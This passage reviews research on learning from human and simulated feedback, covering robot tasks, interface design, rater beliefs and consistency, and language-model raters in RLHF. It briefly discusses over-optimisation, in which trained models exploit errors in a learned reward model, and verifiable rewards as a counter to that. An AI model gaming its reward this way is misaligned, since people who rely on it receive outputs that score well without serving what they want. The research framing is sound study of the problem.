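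Eight people rated clips of the robot arm Reacher, the hopping robot Hopper, or both, and the researchers used 100 ratings per person for each robot. A simulated user rated each clip by the fixed range its return fell in. In the published comparison for Reacher, agents trained on simulated ratings did only slightly better than agents trained on people's ratings. R4 also beat an older rating method when people gave the ratings, averaging returns of −27.65 against −44.62 in Reacher and 1,410 against 724 in Hopper.

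People nevertheless rated quite differently from the simulated user. They chose their own scales, with four to 12 classes, and often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. R4 can tolerate some of this because errors in individual ratings partly average out. The researchers show that with noisy ratings, the loss is smallest when a clip's rank matches the average rating it would receive, so the order is correct as long as better clips get higher ratings on average.

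The small gap in Reacher is compatible with the larger gaps that Metcalf and colleagues found late in training. Kharyal and colleagues' participants rated a fixed set of clips from an agent that had already learned from the true reward. The reward models were therefore trained on skilled behaviour as well as beginners' mistakes. Six of the eight participants also worked in AI, machine learning or reinforcement learning, and a sample this small can't rule out a moderate difference.

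### How often researchers test on people

Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of learning from comparisons, published between 2012 and 2024. Fewer than half tested their methods on anyone other than the authors. Of those that did, only 41% included non-experts, which is at most nine of the 45 studies. None of them reported enough about the participants' gender, ethnicity and education to show who the results might apply to. Kharyal and colleagues still cited the survey in 2026 as a reason to test on people.

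Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also addressed this shortage in *Decomposition and Foresight*, with an 18-user study comparing how human and simulated teachers chose between clips and how the resulting agents behaved. Like Bignold and colleagues, they point out that simulated teachers don't exist for problems nobody has solved yet.

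## How the design of the interface changes the answers

Earlier tests of clip length and of instructions about silence showed that how much an agent learns from an answer depends on how researchers ask for it. Researchers have since varied the screen, what people know about the agent, and the instructions for choosing between clips.

### Five kinds of input on one screen

*RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) presents a configurable tool for collecting several kinds of feedback about the same behaviour. Its example uses recordings of an agent in BabyAI, the grid of rooms in which Watkins and colleagues tested coaching.

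In a session, the person might open a recorded episode, rate it with a slider, and then drag several episodes into order of preference. In one of them the agent makes an unnecessary turn, so the person selects that moment and enters a better action. They then use the same controls to steer the agent, demonstrating how to reach the next important object. Finally, they brush over part of the picture to mark what matters.

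The program converts each input into a record of what it refers to, what the person said about it, who they are and when they answered. It can turn a correction into a comparison in which the corrected version is preferred. If someone rates and ranks the same episodes, researchers can compare the ratings with the rankings. They can also switch inputs off, and choose whether people see random episodes, episodes in order of increasing skill, or those where the reward model's predictions are worst.

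RLHF-Blender could help make simulated users more realistic. Lee and colleagues used one constant, β, for how consistently a simulated user picks the better clip. The RLHF-Blender paper predicts that β will vary with the type of feedback, the task, the stage of training and the person, and suggests averaging a separate value for each factor. For example, if someone has a β of 2 for comparisons and 1 for clips of a nearly finished agent, the average is 1.5, and they would choose a clip that is one point better 82% of the time. The paper acknowledges that measuring every combination of factors is generally infeasible, and the tool was published before its designers had run a large user study.

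### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six types of feedback using simulated users. All the feedback came from the true reward or from agents trained on it:

- For ratings, the program divided the range of returns into ten equal bands and gave each clip a score from 1 to 10.
- For comparisons, it preferred the clip with the higher return and left out pairs with similar returns.
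- For corrections, a trained agent started from the same position as the agent in the clip, and the program kept its attempt only if it earned more.
- For demonstrations, the program took clips of trained agents and recorded them as better than random behaviour.
- For descriptions, it grouped similar state-action pairs into clusters and reported the average true reward of each cluster.
- For descriptive preferences, it reported which of two clusters had the higher average.

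The researchers trained each reward model on 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps, or on 10,000 clusters. They then trained agents on ten tasks involving simulated walking and swimming robots, a robot arm and highway driving.

Agents trained on descriptions and descriptive preferences generally performed best, although demonstrations worked best for the swimming robot. In three of the ten tasks, agents trained on some types of feedback matched the expert agents. In others, including the swimming robot and the four-legged Ant, agents did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

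The success of simulated descriptions is weak evidence of what people could achieve with them. A simulated description gives the reward model a value for one typical state and action, taken directly from the true reward, whereas with a rating or a comparison the model has to infer which of up to 50 steps deserves the credit. No person could put a value on 10,000 combinations of joint angles, speeds and motor forces. In RLHF-Blender, a person gives descriptive feedback by brushing over part of a picture, which conveys far less than the simulated version.

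To test imperfect feedback, Metz and colleagues added noise and controlled the amount with a single setting. At a noise level of 0.1, the random error in a ten-point rating has a standard deviation of about one point. For comparisons, the program added noise to the rewards before choosing, so the noise mostly reversed close decisions. For demonstrations, it added noise to the recorded states and actions.

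The reward models' prediction error kept falling during training for all six types of feedback, even with noise, so the models could still learn from it. But a falling error doesn't guarantee a good agent. The same noise level may also represent very different amounts of human error for different types. A person's mistakes in a demonstration carry over into the next state, whereas this program could disturb a state without changing what came before or after it. The researchers recommend studies with people to find realistic noise levels for each type.

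A reward model can also learn from several types of answer at once. *MAVRL* (2026) does this by calculating how probable each answer would be under a possible reward, so nobody has to set the weight of each type by hand. It reports that this recovers the reward better and produces more robust policies than learning from a single type. But the calculation requires a model of how people give each type of answer, and their answers may change with the interface.

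### Comparing groups instead of pairs

People who compare pairs usually can't choose which clips they see. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a screen that lets them choose. One side shows all the agent's recent behaviours in a circular chart, with similar ones next to each other. Clicking an inner segment selects one behaviour, and clicking an outer segment selects a group. The other side plays the videos of two groups. The person can remove a video that doesn't belong, then says which group is closer to what they want.

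The program turns this judgement into several comparisons, each between one clip from each group. If one group has six clips and the other has four, it samples six pairs so that every clip appears at least once. When the researchers tried using every possible pair (24 in this example), agents often got stuck with mediocre behaviour.

Grey lines on the chart suggest comparisons on which the reward models' predictions differ, and coloured lines show comparisons the person has already made. Seeing these past comparisons helps people avoid repeating the same obvious one. If people only judge that standing is better than lying down, the robot may learn to stand still. It also needs comparisons such as crawling forward against lying still to learn that moving forward is good.

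Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning tried both this screen and ordinary pairs on Hopper, the hopping robot. They gave feedback for 21 minutes with each, and half of them started with the pairs. The instructions closely resembled those Christiano and colleagues gave for the same robot.

| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in the same time | – | 86.7% more |
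| Labels that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average return of the agent | 648 | 1,043 |

The 86.7% counts the pairs the program generated, so it doesn't mean people made 86.7% more judgements. The difference in returns wasn't statistically significant. Groups produced the better agent in seven of ten sessions, but if the two screens were equally good, chance would still give one of them seven or more wins about a third of the time. The lower error rate could come from averaging over several clips, as Kompatscher and colleagues suggest, or from people choosing easier comparisons when they could pick their own.

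Participants found groups more efficient and useful than pairs, but harder to use. The person who trained the best agent in the study said pairs were less mentally demanding. Fatigue might therefore reduce the advantage of groups in sessions much longer than 21 minutes.

The researchers had also tested the method with simulated users. The simulated user of the group interface generated 690 labels, 73% more than the 400 from the simulated user of the pair interface, and its Hopper agents earned 68% more reward. When real people gave the labels, the group interface's agents earned 61% more than the pair interface's. The simulation predicted the direction and rough size of this difference, but real people's agents scored only about half as much as the simulated users' agents with either interface.

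This is surprisingly close, given that the simulated user had an advantage. It chose groups by their actual average returns, so its comparisons covered the full range from bad to good, while people had to find such groups by watching videos. With only ten participants, the close match could be a coincidence.

The benefit came from more than the extra labels. Another simulation limited every method to the same number of labels. Groups selected automatically then did worse than pairs, while groups selected using their actual returns did slightly, but not significantly, better. A label from a group comparison may therefore be less informative than one from an ordinary pair unless the person chooses the groups well.

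The paper reports that automatic groups beat pairs by 41.3%, and that chosen groups beat automatic ones by 28.04%. Its headline improvement of 69.34% is the sum of these two figures. They therefore appear to be differences on a rescaled score, and the agents did not necessarily earn 69% more reward across the six tasks.

### What people think the agent can do

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people take the agent's abilities into account when they compare clips. If a car can take a short road beside a cliff or a longer one inland, for example, the cliff road is the better choice for an excellent driver but a terrible one for a poor driver.

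In Knox and colleagues' regret model, people judge each move as if the best possible play will follow. In Dandekar and colleagues' model, they judge it as if the agent will follow the policy they expect it to have after training. Suppose the cliff road leads to a junction where the correct turn earns 10 points and the wrong one loses 10, while the inland road earns nothing. Under the second model, two people who want the same thing from the car can give opposite answers. Someone who expects the agent to turn correctly 90% of the time values the cliff road at 8 and prefers it, while someone who expects 40% values it at −2 and prefers the inland road.

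Ideally, people would judge clips according to the best policy that training on their answers can produce. Dandekar and colleagues prove that if a person falls short of this ideal and their estimate for one action in one state is off by δ, the agent's return falls by at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The proof assumes that the answers contain no random errors and that the agent follows them exactly.

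They then used a simulated labeller on a seven-by-seven grid to test the effect of mistaken beliefs. The agent gained 200 points for reaching the goal, lost 200 for falling off a cliff, and lost 1 for every other step. It sometimes moved at random, and the labeller assumed a certain rate of random moves when answering. The agents' average returns were as follows.

| Random moves the labeller assumed | Agent with 0% | Agent with 10% | Agent with 30% | Agent with 50% |
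|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief worked best for three of the four agents, but the agent with 10% random moves did better when the labeller assumed it made none. In this grid, underestimating a good agent did more harm than overestimating a clumsy one. Assuming 50% random moves lowered the perfect agent's score by more than 4 points compared with the correct belief, while assuming none lowered the clumsiest agent's score by about 1. Dandekar and colleagues emphasise the danger of overestimating an agent, because it may then learn to walk too close to the cliffs.

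The researchers tested whether people's beliefs affect their answers by showing them clips of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched a video of the car driving safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, the car drove legally along the same route, but faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. The researchers told participants that their answers would help improve the car, to encourage them to think about what it might do next.

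People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen person from the crash group would be more cautious than one from the safe-driving group about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

Of the 259 people recruited, many failed the attention checks, so the analysis covered 46 per group. It included only answers in which people said they were extremely confident. This reduces noise but leaves out hesitant choices, where a belief about the car might matter most.

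The crash video made people describe the car's skills less favourably, according to a language model that scored their comments. But it may also have reminded them how bad crashes are, which would change what they want and not only what they expect of the car. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Showing one group a crash by a different car would help.

MacGlashan and colleagues found a similar effect in people's ratings of a virtual dog. An oracle that adds up true reward would give the same answers regardless of which video came first. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling people about the agent's known limitations, or showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of questions. They didn't train agents on people's answers, so it's unclear how much either step would improve the result.

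### Teaching people to answer as the program expects

A program that learns from comparisons has to assume a rule for how people choose. Researchers can change the rule to fit people better, or try to get people to follow it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took the second approach with three possible rules.

Two of them were the sum of the rewards in a clip and Knox and colleagues' regret, which judges the decisions. The remaining rule, the change in expected return, looks at how things turned out:

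reward in the clip + best expected return from its end − best expected return from its start

When nothing depends on chance, the change in expected return ranks clips in the same order as regret. The two can disagree when a risky choice turns out well by luck. In one of the researchers' examples, a delivery vehicle can enter a tunnel that leads to a random exit, and one exit has a sheep on it, which carries a penalty of 50 points. If the vehicle takes the tunnel unwisely but comes out close to its destination, the clip scores well on the change in expected return and badly on regret. A person who is asked only which clip is better has to decide for themselves whether to reward the result or the decision.

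The researchers tried three ways of influencing this choice: displaying the relevant total for each clip, training people to apply a rule, and changing only the wording of the question. Displaying the totals and training people both produced answers close to the chosen rule. Rewording helped only for certain rules in certain settings.

Displaying the totals isn't practical, because anyone who can calculate them already knows the reward. Training is more useful, but its effect may not last. In a follow-up experiment, people trained on one rule didn't follow it at all when they moved to a new task, possibly because applying it was too tiring.

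Training could make people report something other than what they want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that it changes only how people express their goals, and they held the reward fixed in their experiments. When people teach an agent to pursue their own goals, there is no known reward to check that claim against. People who have learned to ignore where a clip is heading may also withhold information that would have helped the agent.

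### A screen that showed the score

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, used a display of this kind in a test with five volunteers. Their method starts with a rough reward written in advance and uses people's comparisons to learn a correction to it. The volunteers taught a simulated robot arm to open a window, answering 20 questions every 10,000 steps, 400 in total. They saw two animations side by side and pressed an arrow key to choose. The screen showed the total true reward above each animation.

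Cao and colleagues told the volunteers to avoid ties and intended the number only as a reference for difficult pairs. But a volunteer who relies on the number for a difficult pair gives the same answer as an oracle. The labels are therefore not independent of the true reward, so high agreement between these volunteers and an oracle would be weak evidence that the oracle predicts people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that showing people the totals brought their choices close to the corresponding rule, which suggests that the number could strongly influence the volunteers' answers.

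The new method learned faster than PEBBLE from the volunteers' answers and reached a higher success rate. Showing the volunteers the totals is less of a problem for this comparison if they saw them with both methods. But it makes the result weaker evidence of how the new method would work outside the laboratory, where there would be no true reward to show.

Cao and colleagues report cases in which most volunteers chose the clip with the lower total, even though they could see the score. They explain that movement can earn a high score and still look clumsy or indirect. The reward for this task depends on how close the hand is to the handle and how far the window still has to move, but not on how smooth the movement is. The volunteers apparently cared enough about smoothness to go against the score.

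The paper doesn't report how often this happened, so these cases don't show how independent the labels were overall. Hiding the totals from some volunteers would have shown directly how much the display influenced people's choices.

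## Language models standing in for human raters

When asked for the five most common causes of stress, one model in *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) named five in a single sentence, and another gave a numbered list with explanations. Nobody has programmed a true reward for such answers, so developers ask people which answer is better and treat their choices as the standard.

The rest of the training works much as it does for robots. The agent is a language model, its state is the text so far, and its action is the next piece of text. A reward model learns from people's choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, and the language model then learns to write answers with a high predicted reward. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

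In a robot task, a simulated user bases its judgments on the true reward, and researchers can check whether people agree with them. For a chatbot, the simulated user can only imitate people's choices, so researchers test how well it predicts those choices. They often report a win rate instead of a normalised return. The win rate is the share of requests on which raters prefer the chatbot's answer to a fixed reference model's answer.

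### Thirteen simulated raters

Dubois and colleagues wanted a cheap way to develop learning methods before trying them on people. They trained LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, to copy 10,000 example answers. The model then wrote two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions, and both people and simulated raters judged the pairs. The people were 16 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, picked from 34 candidates because they agreed with the researchers' own choices, so the workers were probably more alike than the general public.

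The simplest simulated rater was GPT-4 with one prompt, set to give the same answer every time. The full version imitated disagreement between people with a pool of 13 raters built from GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model, Davinci003. The raters had different prompts and examples, and two had instructions to favour long or short answers. The simulator also reversed 25% of the choices used for training, to imitate people who contradict themselves. An experiment with this simulator cost $70, compared with $3,150 for one with people.

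Without the reversals, the pool agreed with the majority of three people on 65% of pairs, about as often as another person did (66%). Both figures are low, since guessing would score 50%. Reversing a quarter of the choices lowers the pool's expected agreement to 57.5% (0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25).

The simulated raters also shared some of people's preferences. People preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated raters 64%. They preferred answers with lists 69% and 63% of the time, respectively. But the simulated raters also had biases of their own, such as favoring whichever answer came first in the prompt, so the program showed the answers in random order.

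### Whether the methods ranked the same

Dubois and colleagues also tested whether simulated raters rank learning methods as people do. They trained and scored each method with simulated raters, then again with people. The win rates below are against Davinci003.

| Model | Simulated raters | People |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 answers, according to the reward model | 45.0% | 50.7% |
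| Copying answers that the reward model scored highly | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Starting model with more example answers | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Starting model | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Copying the preferred answer in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The four methods that learn from comparisons came out in the same order both times. That order would match by chance once in 24 tries, so this is fairly good evidence. The only reversal was between the two models that hadn't learned from comparisons.

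The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical rankings. That figure includes models the researchers hadn't trained, such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA 7B, which differ so much in quality that almost any rater would rank them correctly. For the six models in the table, the correlation is 0.94.

Training settings carried over from simulated to human feedback less well than rankings did. PPO includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, and the researchers chose a penalty ten times as large for human feedback as for simulated feedback. They attribute such differences to the scale of the reward models' outputs.

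### Removing the variability

Reversing a quarter of the simulated raters' choices helped to predict how training would go with human raters. When people supplied the choices, win rates rose at first as a method pushed the predicted reward higher, and then fell. This is over-optimisation, the same problem that Ibarz and colleagues' Atari agents had with frozen reward models. The simulated pool with reversals produced the same rise and fall, whereas win rates kept rising with GPT-4 and a single prompt.

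A researcher who relied on GPT-4 alone would have concluded that picking the best of 1,024 answers was much better than PPO, but people preferred PPO. Yet GPT-4 agreed with people on 65% of pairs, more than the pool with reversals did. Label agreement was a poor guide here, as it was in Metcalf and colleagues' experiment with the walker.

Dubois and colleagues think the difference comes from how much the raters vary. One person's choice differed from the majority of other human choices 35% of the time. The rate was 10% for GPT-4, 26% for the pool and 43% for the pool with reversals. GPT-4's consistent choices were easy for a reward model to learn, which presumably left fewer errors to exploit.

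The reversals mattered more than the variety of raters, because the pool of 13 didn't produce over-optimisation without them. But the researchers chose a reversal rate of 25% because it was the lowest they tried that produced the effect; 17.5% did not. The simulator therefore reproduces over-optimisation partly because they tuned it to, which is weaker evidence than a prediction would be. People also probably contradict themselves more on close pairs than on obvious ones, while the program reversed both equally often.

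### Training on simulated choices

Developers can also use simulated raters to train a chatbot that people will use, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Raters used for this are better without the disagreements and mistakes that a simulator of human raters has to reproduce.

Dubois and colleagues had people compare several models with Davinci003. PPO trained on human choices won 55% of comparisons, PPO trained on GPT-4's choices won 50%, and PPO trained on the pool with reversals won 43%, no better than the starting model's 44%. Simulated raters had scored this last approach ten points above the starting model. The simulator was therefore much better at ranking methods than at showing whether a particular model had improved.

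The advantage of training on human choices rather than GPT-4's is less certain. Each win rate is based on 805 instructions and has a standard error of nearly 2 points. The model trained on human choices also had an advantage because the people who scored the models came from the same small group that had made those choices. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so a current model might supply better training labels.

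### A reward model as the user

A reward model trained on people's choices can serve as a simulated user too. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used one to test how far better questions could reduce the number of answers needed to train a chatbot. They built the reward model on Gemini 1.5 Pro and used it to train Gemma, a much smaller language model with nine billion parameters.

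For each request, Gemma writes two answers and the simulated user assigns a reward to each. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the two rewards into the probability of choosing each answer, and the simulated user picks one at random according to those probabilities. Like the noisy user in *B-Pref*, it therefore makes inconsistent choices mainly when the two rewards are close, which is probably more realistic than reversing a fixed quarter of all choices.

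Offline RLHF, the standard method in the comparison, collects every choice before learning starts, using answers from the untrained model. The new method updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices. For each request, the language model generates 16 answers, and the rater chooses between the two on which 100 versions of the reward model disagree most. When a request asks whether a remark is positive or negative, a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" is informative, whereas one between "Positive" and "Positive sentiment" would add almost no information.

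The new method, using fewer than 20,000 choices, matched offline RLHF using 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project that it would do as well with a million choices as the offline method would with a billion, a thousandfold reduction. This projection is far less certain than the tenfold reduction because it extends the offline method's curve to 5,000 times the largest number of choices tested.

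The paper reports no test with people. The simulated user, a reward model, supplied the choices and also determined the win rates, which average its preference probabilities over 1,000 new requests. If it overvalues long answers, a model that learns to write long answers scores higher. The results therefore show how quickly each method learns what the reward model rewards, which may not be what people want.

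The simulated user was also unusually easy to model. It drew its choices from the same formula that the learner assumed, using one fixed set of rewards, whereas real raters disagree with one another and change their standards. Asghari and colleagues argue that their results are more likely to carry over to people because Gemini 1.5 Pro is much larger than the model trained on its choices, so those choices are more complex than anything the learner could produce. This makes the test harder, but the choices may still differ from those people would make. Crowd workers cost 30 cents per comparison in 2023. At that rate, 20,000 human choices would cost about $6,000 and 200,000 about $60,000, so a direct test seems affordable for a large laboratory.

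### Predicting one person's choices

Both of these simulators imitate raters in general. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a University of Chicago doctoral dissertation, tested whether a language model could stand in for particular people. About 100 people familiar with Chicago's housing market each compared ten pairs of descriptions of homes for sale, written by estate agents or by AI. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then predicted a person's later choices from their first few and the reasons they gave for them.

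The predictions were right 61.6% of the time overall. They were right more than half the time for 79.2% of the people, whereas random guessing would achieve this for at most about half of them. Yang concludes that AI feedback may be useful for preliminary checks but is too inaccurate to replace human evaluation reliably.

The 61.6% accuracy isn't far below the 65% agreement in the 2023 study, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison. A researcher ranking two methods can average over thousands of choices, so errors that favour neither method cancel out, but averaging over other buyers doesn't help a program that writes for one buyer.

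More than half of the errors (56.1%) had no clear pattern. In others, the model favoured the longer description too strongly. Some buyers wrote that the descriptions made no difference to them but still voted confidently for one, and some made choices that contradicted the preferences they had stated earlier. Probably no simulated rater could have predicted those choices from what the buyers had said.

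### How consistent people are

The same rater may score identical answers differently. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one person rated the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. The user had written "Hello", and the chatbot had replied with a greeting and an offer of help. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses such cases to argue that researchers should check whether a rating expresses a preference before they train on it.

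Researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM in which a person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real opinion, and 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the person had in mind. These classifications are the researchers' own interpretations.

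Wording also affected the ratings. In PluriHarms, another collection, 100 people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests asked for the same thing in different words, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request.

Raters' inconsistency limits how accurately any simulated user can predict their choices. If a person chooses answer A four times out of five, two of their own choices match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and always predicting A, the best possible strategy, is right 80% of the time. Agreement of 65% may therefore be closer to the limit than it looks. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a steady tendency like this can be a weak preference worth learning. They are more concerned about ratings that reflect no preference or depend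 on irrelevant wording.

### Leaving out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests in PluriHarms. The measure of inconsistency behind this result doesn't use repeated ratings. The researchers sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy, and calculated for each rater

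inconsistency = variance of ratings within a theme / expected variance in a random group of the rater's ratings

A value near 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within the theme as across all themes. This could be a sign of carelessness, but a careful reader could also get a high value by rating a mild privacy question 20 and a serious violation of privacy 90.

The filter removed every rater above the median, which is half of them and not just a few unreliable ones. The program then drew five raters at random for each request and took their majority verdict. Drawing five different people can change a borderline verdict, so some reversals probably had nothing to do with consistency. An appendix reports 17 reversals when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but it doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

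The effect on average ratings is clearer, with the more consistent half of the raters rating requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half. Leaving out the less consistent raters would probably make a reward model stricter as well as less noisy. Simulated users trained on one half would also tend to give different answers from those trained on the other.

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models. Metcalf and colleagues' experiment gives some reason for caution, although it removed pairs rather than raters. Keeping only the pairs on which people agreed most made the agents worse at standing and walking.

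### Answers that a program can check

Some requests to a chatbot do have a true reward. In a multiple-choice question from Asghari and colleagues, a man walks at 10 km/h, and would have gone 20 km further in the same time at 14 km/h. The question is how far he walked. The extra 4 km/h adds 20 km in five hours, so the answer is 50 km. The model trained by offline RLHF answered 33.33 km, which wasn't one of the options, while the model trained by the new method chose 50 km. A program with the answer key could have scored both answers without a rater.

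Training on such checks is known as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, recommends it wherever a task allows, for example when a program can compare a mathematical answer with the answer key or run tests on code. The check is nearly free and always gives the same answer the same score. It also replaces the learned reward model. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes this replacement as an attempt to stop language models from exploiting the reward model's errors.

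But a check can be less informative than a person's choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that checks are often less noisy than human feedback, but correct answers may be rare. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, almost every check returns zero, and each result carries only about 0.011 bits of information on average. A comparison from a rater who errs at random 25% of the time can carry up to 0.19 bits, because the rater can still say which of two wrong solutions is closer to correct.

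By this count, the check catches up once the model succeeds on about 3% of attempts, and it carries a full bit when the model succeeds on half of them. A program can also run the check far more often than it would be practical to ask a person. But these figures are only upper limits on what each signal conveys, and the two signals measure different things. On the walking question, a random guess among the four options is right a quarter of the time, and a check of the final answer rewards a correct guess as much as a clear explanation.

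*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats automatic checks as a complement to human feedback because they usually cover only a narrow part of what makes an answer good. A program can't check answers to most open-ended requests for help, such as the question about stress. Ghafouri and colleagues add that human preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, even as developers use more automatic checks.
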